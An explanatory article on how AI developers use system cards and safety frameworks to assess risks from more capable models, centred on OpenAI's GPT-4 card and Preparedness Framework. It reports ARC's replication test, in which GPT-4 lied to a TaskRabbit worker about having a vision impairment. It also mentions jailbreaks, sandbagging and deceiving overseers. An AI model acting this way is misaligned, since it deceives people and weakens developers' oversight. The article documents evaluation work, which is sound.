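# How AI Developers Categorise and Assess the Risks That Come with More Capable Models

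## What system cards are and how capability came to count as a source of risk

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes the risks it looked for in a model, how it tested for them, what it found and which protections it added. Developers usually publish one on the day they release the model. The best-known cards are for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini.

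*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the computing power used in training. Which models count as frontier changes as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019 but is far behind the frontier now.

A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs, and it sometimes includes the system card, as OpenAI's GPT-4 report did. A model card is an older and shorter form, a page or two about a single trained model. A system card covers the model together with what surrounds it, such as filters, usage rules and monitoring. In practice the titles vary, and *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) treats system cards, model cards and preparedness reports together as public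 accounts of a model's capability and risk and the developer's reasons for releasing it.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. A system card reports one model's results against the rules in its developer's framework.

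OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) applies a framework that rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories. Under the rule at the time, which OpenAI has since rewritten, it could deploy a model only if the rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or below, and could continue developing one only if the rating was high or below. GPT‑4o, a model that can listen and speak, was rated low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so OpenAI could release it. Much of the card covers issues outside those four categories, including copyrighted music and whether the model works equally well for speakers with different accents. A system card can therefore cover more risks than the framework behind it, including some that can't formally block a release.

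### The vocabulary of testing

A model's capabilities are the things it can do when someone makes a proper attempt to elicit them, even if it does not do them in ordinary use. These capabilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Developers therefore cannot safely infer one ability from another, which is part of why system cards have become long.

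Many abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A model that writes working software can also help write malicious software, and a developer that trained this skill away would remove most of what its customers pay for.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with the tools they already had. A satnav gives a visitor a lot of uplift but gives very little to a taxi driver who has worked the same town for twenty years. The comparison matters because a model can give correct answers about something dangerous and still add little to what a search engine or a textbook offers. Uplift also varies with who is asking and what they already know.

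Developers look for what can go wrong through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases, starting with ten people who tested an early version of the model. Later, 65 people tested the near-final model through the phone app that customers would use.

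Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, by finding better prompts, giving it tools or training it further. Weak elicitation is dangerous because it leads a developer to underestimate the model and conclude that it cannot do something which a more persistent user later gets it to do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, made a related point about GPT-4 in March 2023. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much the model could do at release, so nobody knew the full range of misuses either (quoted in Willison, 2023).

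A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers risk. For AI models, the usual safeguards are training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and restricting access. Developers tend to combine several because each one can fail. Users can still sometimes get harmful output from a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, an image generator, describes a check on the request before it reaches the generator, another on any pictures the user has uploaded, and a last one on the finished image before the user sees it.

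A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer says it needs extra safeguards. Parents set a similar threshold when they decide in advance to put up a stair gate once their baby can crawl. The World Internet Conference recommends setting AI thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. One reason to do so is that a company with a finished model and a competitor close behind has an incentive to conclude that a result is not so serious.

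### How a more capable model can bring more risk

Capability can produce risk in three ways. A model may do something harmful that earlier models could not do. It may do a familiar harmful thing better or more cheaply. Or people may trust it more, so that the errors it still makes do more damage. This division is a reading aid and does not come from the developers, who mostly sort risks by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from widespread use across society).

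GPT-4o's voice is an example of a new ability, since a text-only model cannot imitate how someone sounds. GPT-4o could generate human-sounding speech from a short clip, which would be useful for fraud by impersonation. In rare cases during testing, it began speaking in a voice like the tester's without being asked. OpenAI responded by limiting the model to a few preset voices and adding a classifier, a separate program that checks the output and stops it if the voice deviates from the preset one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o image generation system card addendum* likewise says that a later feature, image generation inside GPT-4o, brings some new risks. It covers only the marginal risks, meaning those the feature adds to the existing ones.

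A model can make an old harm cheaper. One example is phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, which was already cheap before language models existed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, observed that spam, phishing and misinformation often depend on people who can write well enough, and that a model which writes well removes that bottleneck. The paper also explained why the gain might come suddenly. If a disinformation bot writes coherent posts 99% of the time, a human still has to read every post to find the 1% that are nonsense, so the operation can grow only as fast as its supply of readers. A modest further gain in reliability could remove the need for those readers. Because people can already write convincing phishing emails, showing that a model can too proves little, and testers need to compare cost, speed or success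 with and without the model.

Growing trust is the least intuitive of these mechanisms because a better model may lead to a worse outcome. If an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in every hundred, its users may learn to check everything and catch most of the mistakes. If its successor gives only one, they may stop checking and miss it. Whether the total damage rises depends on what people use the answers for, so it can't be determined from the error rate alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it. Measuring this bias requires observing how people use the model, not just testing the model.

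Some problems shrink as models improve. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers tested whether models could work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people at work. The largest model was the most accurate, at 64%. It was also the only one that did better with female pronouns than with male ones when the pronoun referred to the person identified by occupation. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are less prone to errors caused by bias. Yet the same model still associated 83% of the 388 occupations tested more strongly with men than with women. A system card can therefore include risks that are not capability-linked, meaning risks that do not arise or grow because the model can do more.

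### Before March 2023

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, which came before the system card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were responding to systems that failed some people more than others, such as commercial face recognition software that could not detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT. The card was a record of one or two pages for each released model. Its nine headings included intended use, the data behind the evaluation, and results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as age and gender together. They compared the notes on unsuitable uses to the warning labels on food and toys. Their two worked examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments, could do little beyond those tasks. None of the nine headings was about deliberate misuse.

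OpenAI connected capability to misuse a few months later. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages, and it could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that people might use this ability to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published a much smaller one with 117 million parameters. Three months later it released a 345-million-parameter version, reasoning that its misuse risk was higher than the smaller model's but substantially lower than the full model's.

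That is already a rough ranking of risk by capability. Without a measured threshold to apply, OpenAI weighed factors such as how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build something equivalent, and what signs of misuse it could find. It said it remained uncertain about some of these. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time".

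OpenAI's analysis became more systematic with GPT-3 in 2020. The researchers borrowed a scheme from computer security in which risk combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. To look for potential attackers, they monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. They found plenty of discussion of misuse after GPT-2 came out, but fewer experiments since then and no successful use. Professional threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not visibly changed their operations either. The researchers concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skill actors was not immediate, but that "significant improvements in reliability could change this". This was in effect a capability threshold, though OpenAI did not quantify it or commit to any action if a model reached it.

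*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion about GPT-3, ends with a list of open research questions. One is what tests could qualify a model as safe or unsafe for use in a particular context. Another is how much money and skill misuse would take compared with other ways of reaching the same goal, a question now commonly discussed as uplift.

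The name "system card" came from Meta, whose *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype that explained how Instagram orders the posts in a user's feed. Meta argued that a model card leaves too much out, because the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one product and choose recommendations in another. The system card was meant to help ordinary users understand a product, with little attention to danger.

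Two months later, in April 2022, OpenAI used the format differently, to describe the risks and limitations of DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It published this early system card when it opened the system to a limited number of trusted users. The card set out initial findings on potential risks and the mitigations OpenAI was adding. OpenAI also worried that merely demonstrating the technology might lead others to invest more in similar systems. A journalist whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces saw a change from the release of GPT-3, when OpenAI had given vetted companies commercial access while scholars were still probing the model for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told the journalist in 2021 that commercial access and this research had so far happened in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models".

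In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 that listed twelve risk areas. System cards have since become the usual way for frontier developers to account for a release. Readers of any card can ask which risks the developer named, who chose those risks for testing, and how the resulting rating changed the release.

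## The twelve risk areas in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. The model was a large step up from GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

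OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with that report, separates "known risks", which smaller language models also carry, from "new risk surfaces", which OpenAI attributed to GPT-4's additional capabilities. The known risks include hate speech, advice on planning attacks, social bias and insecure code. OpenAI did not sort its twelve risk areas into these two groups, and several areas include both kinds of risk. For example, harmful content was already a known risk, but GPT-4 without safeguards could also give more detailed guidance on illegal activities.

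OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the list was "not intended to represent an optimal, hierarchical taxonomy", and conceded that any such list favours some ways of seeing the problem. The areas also overlap, as OpenAI noted, so the number twelve has no special meaning. For example, a crime statistic that GPT-4 invents is a hallucination. It is also disinformation if someone asked for it to mislead voters, and a case of overreliance if a journalist prints it unchecked.

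The last column of the table shows which of the three mechanisms described earlier apply to each risk area: a new ability, an old harm done better or more cheaply, or misplaced trust.

| Risk area | Capability OpenAI linked to it | Main finding | How capability adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Convincing, believable text | GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 19 and 29 percentage points on two kinds of internal test, but still made things up | Trust |
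| Harmful content | More detailed guidance on harmful or illegal acts | An early version produced hate speech and help with planning attacks; the launch version was much safer | Old harm, done better |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | None in particular; wide use could entrench biases | Both versions continued to reinforce social biases | Mostly none |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Realistic text aimed at a chosen audience | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor | Old harm, cheaper |
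| Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | Finding and explaining public but obscure information | Research took less time than with search engines, but many answers were vague or wrong | Old harm, cheaper |
| Privacy | Combining several kinds of information in one answer | GPT-4 could help someone try to identify a private individual, given outside data | Old harm, cheaper |
| Cybersecurity | Explaining code and drafting messages | GPT-4 helped with phishing emails but was poor at building attacks on software flaws | Old harm, cheaper |
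| Potential for risky emergent behaviours | Long-term planning and gaining resources | Early versions were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources | New ability |
| Interactions with other systems | Using outside tools in sequence | With tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a known drug | New ability; old harm, cheaper |
| Economic impacts | Doing skilled work | OpenAI ran no test, but expected effects even on jobs such as legal services | Old harm, cheaper |
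| Acceleration | State-of-the-art performance, which spurs rivals | Forecasters predicted that a later, quieter launch would reduce it | None of the three |
| Overreliance | Convincing text with errors that are harder to spot | OpenAI expected it to grow with capability | Trust |

Some areas fit more than one mechanism. Tool use gave GPT-4 a new capability, but a trained chemist could already do the same work by hand, so for that person the model only saves time. In the weapons area, trusting GPT-4 can hinder an attacker. Its wrong answers often looked persuasive, and OpenAI noted that such errors could delay or sabotage someone who followed them. Acceleration fits none of the three mechanisms because the harm comes from how other developers respond.

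### How OpenAI tested the model

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually involved more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, economics, law and healthcare. It chose areas where earlier AI systems had caused problems or where users were showing more interest. It first tested the areas it guessed were riskiest, then adjusted the list and ran further rounds as it added safeguards. The news site Sifted reported that one of the experts, Paul Röttger, tried to make the model produce harmful text, such as a recruitment message for a terrorist group. After he reported the outputs, OpenAI worked on the problem and he tried again.

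OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4. The early version could follow instructions but had few safeguards. The launch version was trained further to be helpful and harmless. Human trainers ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give answers like the ones they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second copy of GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

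When discussing risk, OpenAI often described the early version's behaviour, sensibly, because a refusal can hide an ability. People could still get round the launch version's refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and OpenAI acknowledged that the underlying abilities remained in the model. The card did not cover image input or customers' own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

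OpenAI also built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. It gave the model prompts meant to draw out such content, then used classifiers and human reviewers to judge the answers. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a public set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures mostly concern problems that smaller models already had. For weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, where OpenAI was more worried about new abilities, it published no comparable scores and relied on the experts' judgement.

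OpenAI admitted that its choice of experts was skewed. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding experts favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The safeguards had a similar bias, since OpenAI designed and tested them mostly in English and from an American point of view.

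One clear example from expert probing is enough to show that a model can do something, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have managed to elicit the ability. Expert probing also doesn't measure how often a problem occurs, and OpenAI said it chose the card's examples by hand to illustrate particular concerns.

Some of the testers called for further testing. Heather Frase, who examined whether GPT-4 could help criminals, wanted tests under working conditions because "things behave differently once they're actually in use", according to *OpenAI’s red team*, a post by CSET, the research centre where she worked. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing had to go further. OpenAI later wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that no single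 process could capture every risk.

### Misuse, bias and work

The weapons testing came closest to measuring uplift. Red teamers researched a set of questions with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4. In some cases they saved several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key driver of risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts could understand. It expected people without formal scientific training to benefit most.

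The testers also found that many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and that longer answers tended to contain more errors. They could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. Besides information, a weapon-maker needs materials and equipment that are often hard to obtain. OpenAI did not publish the number of testers or their individual times, so the comparison shows that GPT-4 helped but not by how much on average. The testers also did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model this way. Even so, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), called the card "unusually explicit".

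Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in software if the code was short enough for it to take in at once. It performed poorly at building working attacks on those flaws. It was better at phishing, and one tester used it to draft emails aimed at a particular company's employees, although it struggled to identify targets or use recent facts about them. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was not vastly better than earlier models in this area, but that it continued a trend of making some steps of an attack cheaper.

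On disinformation, OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at writing misleading text because it did better at related language tasks. In red-team tests, GPT-4 produced plausible plans for setting two factions of a group against each other, and it wrote realistic messages when given personal details about a target. It also picked up on subtle cues about what a user wanted to hear. Its tendency to invent facts made it less useful to propagandists who needed to be accurate.

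The privacy findings show how harmless abilities can combine to create a privacy risk. GPT-4 could connect a university email address with a phone number from the same state and explain the link in a single answer. Neither fact is sensitive alone, but someone with outside data could use the same reasoning to try to identify a person.

Bias is the area with the weakest link to capability. Both versions of GPT-4 reinforced stereotypes, as earlier models had, and some versions hedged when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI warned that safeguards can make bias worse, for example if a model refuses to write insults about one group but agrees to write them about another. OpenAI focused on how the model portrays groups and did much less work on whether it would distribute jobs, loans or other opportunities fairly.

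The section on economic impacts contains predictions but no test results. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even jobs that require years of education, and noted that automation has historically increased inequality. It also suggested that the model might entrench businesses that are already well known, because ChatGPT showed one response to each question and everyone who asked for the best bagel shop in New York might get the same answer.

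### What GPT-4 could do with other tools

Most of the tests treated GPT-4 as a program that answers questions, but for the area called "interactions with other systems", a red teamer connected it to outside tools, including a search of the scientific literature and a catalogue of chemicals for sale. The red teamer asked GPT-4 to find compounds similar to an existing leukaemia drug and identify ones that a customer could buy, which it did by using the tools in turn. The drug was benign, but OpenAI pointed out that someone could use the same procedure for a dangerous substance.

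This demonstration used one favourable example, so it gives no success rate. It shows why testing a model alone can underestimate the risk, as the same model may do more once a user connects it to other software. *OpenAI's red team* (Financial Times, 2023) described a similar approach by Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor who gave GPT-4 access to scientific papers and other sources.

OpenAI also worried about interactions among users. If several banks asked GPT-4 about threats to the economy and received similar advice, they might all take the same risk without realising it, and testing a single conversation would not reveal the problem.

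### The Alignment Research Center's replication test

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to several versions of GPT-4 so that it could look for power-seeking, meaning behaviour that gains resources or resists shutdown. The concern is that a capable system might do both even if nobody asked it to, because having more resources and continuing to run make almost any goal easier to reach. ARC tested one form of power-seeking, the ability to replicate autonomously and acquire resources.

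A language model produces only text, so ARC wrote a program that turned the text into actions. The program described the available tools to the model, carried out each command the model wrote, and returned the result so the model could choose its next step. The model could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

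The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity, and hiring people online for simple jobs. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 magazine interview, that the researchers imagined the easiest way an AI could take control and then tested the model on the hardest steps. When the model failed, they considered whether slightly better tools would have let it succeed, and gave it those tools. Sometimes a researcher chose the best of several outputs or corrected an invented fact. These interventions were a rough substitute for fine-tuning, which ARC could not do.

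The researchers tested what the model could do, not what it tended to do. Barnes said its refusals were not much of an obstacle, and that she would not have relied on them even if they had been.

In one run that became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI's brief account, the worker jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Vice reported that GPT-4 had deceived a real person "in order to get what it wanted done", though it also noted that OpenAI had published only "the broad contours" of the experiment.

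ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the full sequence, in which people did more of the work than the short version suggests. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher operated the web browser on the model's instructions. The worker opened the account, but the login page showed another CAPTCHA. The model proposed giving it to another copy of itself, which could not see images either. The researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

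The worker solved the CAPTCHA, but the site showed yet another, and the worker asked the question about robots. After the model gave its excuse, the worker solved that one too. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model returned to the login page. The researcher did not want to bother the worker again and ended the run.

Nobody had suggested the lie to GPT-4, but the researchers had given it the plan of hiring a human. The episode is therefore good evidence that the model could deceive someone convincingly when a task seemed to require it, but poor evidence that it would set out to deceive people without such a task.

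ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Barnes gave the example of a phishing campaign in which the model knew all the steps but sent the email before building the website that the email linked to.

This negative result did not cover the released version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

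ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, tested the released model in a follow-up. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports how four agents (models connected to software that lets them act) performed on 12 tasks. One agent used a pre-release version of GPT-4, two used the March release, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. The researchers overrode refusals but no longer gave hints to an agent that was stuck. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. While preparing a phishing email, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target.

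Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild. They also stressed that the tests set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because fine-tuning them or building better software around them could produce a more competent agent. METR still evaluates models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

### Hallucinations and overreliance

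OpenAI had better data on hallucinations than on most other risk areas. A closed-domain hallucination happens when a user asks the model to rely only on a given text and it adds something that is not there, such as an extra detail in a summary. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

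The product page, OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023), instead describes the model as 40% more likely to give factual answers. The two claims are compatible, since a 19-point rise from a score of about 48% is a relative gain of 40%. The closed-domain figure warrants some caution because OpenAI used GPT-4 itself, alongside human reviewers, to detect those hallucinations, and a model may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

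Despite this progress, OpenAI argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust them more, as described earlier. People tend to judge a model by its answers on subjects they know. An accountant might ask several questions about tax, find every answer correct, and then trust the model about a drug interaction, where she would not notice an error. If a model makes half as many mistakes but its users miss three times as large a share of them, the number of unnoticed mistakes rises by half. OpenAI had not measured users' trust, so it had shown only that this could happen.

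The technical report contains a related finding about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but OpenAI found that later training, which taught it to behave as people preferred, made its calibration significantly worse. ChatGPT users did not see these confidence figures, so any effect on their trust would have been indirect.

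Overreliance means trusting or depending on a model too much. OpenAI wrote that it "likely increases with model capability and reach", partly because the model's remaining mistakes become harder for an average user to detect. Overreliance might also cause users to lose skills or never learn them.

Some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that having the model express doubt, an obvious remedy, could backfire because users came to trust a model that seemed cautious. Users might also stop noticing the warnings over time. OpenAI gave no details of these studies. The claim about capability is a prediction that tests of the model alone could not confirm. OpenAI left much of the remedy to the companies building products on GPT-4, asking them to document the model's limits and tell users to evaluate its answers critically.

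### Acceleration and the decision to release

OpenAI was also concerned that releasing GPT-4 could set off a race that might weaken safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, publicity or commercial terms would affect concrete signs of such a race.

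The forecasters predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would launching it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability themselves. A separate analysis suggested that GPT-4's main international effect would be increased demand for competing products in other countries.

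OpenAI described this forecasting as experimental. It did not publish the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders could not judge whether another six months would have made much difference. OpenAI said it had already spent six months on safety work partly because it was concerned about acceleration, but it did not explain why it decided against waiting longer.

OpenAI did not specify in the card what result in any of the twelve areas would have stopped the release. It described its decision as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. It advised other developers to require assurance that a model above a "safety critical threshold" is safe enough, but it did not define the threshold. Barnes said in June 2023 that her team at ARC was still working out when it would tell a developer not to release a model. Its provisional threshold was whether a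 model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted.

Some, but not all, of the twelve areas later became formal categories with their own thresholds. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI still listed emotional overreliance and economic impacts among the subjects that needed more study.

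## How developers choose which severe risks to track

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card covered twelve risk areas but set no fixed consequence for any of them. Nine months later, the company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories in which a high enough rating would block a release: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without help).

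OpenAI chose which risks to track mainly by the size of the harm. It confined the framework to catastrophic risk, which it defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or lead to the death or severe harm of many people. A biased job reference or an invented legal citation does real harm, but far less than that. Four of the twelve older areas have recognisable successors on the new list: weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation and risky emergent behaviours.

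The list had settled within a few months. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI said it planned to track cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability ARC had looked for in GPT-4. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's new Preparedness team, gave nearly the same list in a statement to the US Senate, but replaced replication with "model autonomy". Some of these categories covered more than one risk. Model autonomy could also include AI systems that do AI research, and OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion.

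### Tripwires and unknown risks

OpenAI rated each subject separately because abilities improve at different rates. A model might get much better at hacking while its biology skills stay the same, and an average of the two would hide the change. A rise in any one category was enough to trigger OpenAI's commitments. Testers can also bring out more of a model's ability when they tailor prompts or fine-tuning to one subject, and specialists in that subject can write better tests. Separate categories also allow narrower remedies. If only the chemistry results are worrying, a developer can restrict the model's use for chemistry without restricting other subjects.

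OpenAI acknowledged that the categories interact and that it grouped some risks for operational reasons and to keep the list short. It called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative".

It described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. With tripwires, a developer watches for a few abilities instead of trying to list every disaster. For example, an AI system might escape its developer's control in countless ways, but nearly all of them require it to act by itself for some time, and many also involve breaking into computers or persuading someone to help. If a model lacks those abilities, its developer can set aside the scenarios that depend on them without having thought of each one. However, the tripwires would miss a catastrophe that the developer hadn't imagined and that required none of the four abilities.

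OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process, under the heading "unknown unknowns", for finding risks it had missed. Staff would follow outside research and watch for new kinds of misuse, then judge whether OpenAI needed another category and what its levels should be. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would oversee the work.

### The five criteria of April 2025

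In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was still using the original four categories and preparing an update. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) followed in April and included five explicit criteria for choosing categories. A risk becomes a tracked category only if it meets all five. OpenAI tests for tracked categories in every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for them in advance.

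- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
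- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

The fixed 2021 baseline in the fourth criterion matters because it includes the combined effect of small improvements across models. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best tools available on the day of its release, those improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model adding much.

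A slow harm can meet the fifth criterion if it is irremediable. AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, might cause harm over months. OpenAI included it because it thinks abilities might grow too quickly for human oversight to catch up, making the risk potentially irremediable.

OpenAI also created research categories for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria. Some of these abilities are too poorly understood to measure. Others would do no direct damage but could defeat the tests and safeguards that the tracked categories depend on. The table shows where each original category went.

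| Category in December 2023 | Place since April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Kept |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical: tracked. Nuclear and radiological: research | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work without classified information |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: tracked. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: research | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests; the threat models for the other two are immature |
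| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Does not fit the criteria, including the definition of severe harm |
| (none) | Sandbagging, and undermining safeguards: research | Either could weaken OpenAI's tests or protections |

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, and by what steps. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than in real use, usually by doing worse on purpose. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting flaws in safety code.

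Research categories have no binding thresholds, but they can affect an assessment. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans to use a test method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities. If a model has reached the High level in a tracked category, the case for its safeguards must hold up despite any behaviour testers have found that undermines them. OpenAI's planned response to autonomous replication is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI also committed to developing threat models and tests for all five areas, and to publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible".

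### Two weapons risks put through the criteria

OpenAI has not published a score for each risk against each criterion, but readers can infer most of its assessment from the reasons it gives. The old CBRN category is a good example because the 2025 revision split it in two.

The risk that a model could help someone with basic training in biology make and release a known pathogen meets the criteria for tracking. The route to harm is plausible because a beginner would get stuck at many points in the laboratory where an expert could help. It is measurable because specialists can write questions about each stage of the work, and OpenAI already uses tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release. The harm would be severe, since an epidemic could kill thousands of people. The help would be net new if the same beginner would have failed with the tools of 2021. The harm may also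 be irremediable, because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release.

If a model could help a small group build a nuclear weapon, the harm would be severe and immediate. It would also be net new, because such a group can't build one today. The plausibility of this risk is debatable, since the group would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, both of which OpenAI pointed to as barriers.

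OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category because it cannot measure the risk properly. Much of the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is secret, and without access to it, OpenAI's staff cannot write a proper test or be sure that they would recognise a correct answer. OpenAI concluded that the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

OpenAI does not track nuclear risk or set a threshold for it, even though a nuclear explosion would be at least as bad as many of the harms it does track. This is mainly because of a limit on what the tester can know. OpenAI still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk weapons questions, and tests whether the models refuse. It also plans to work with the US government on how to assess the risk.

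### The case for a short list and the case against it

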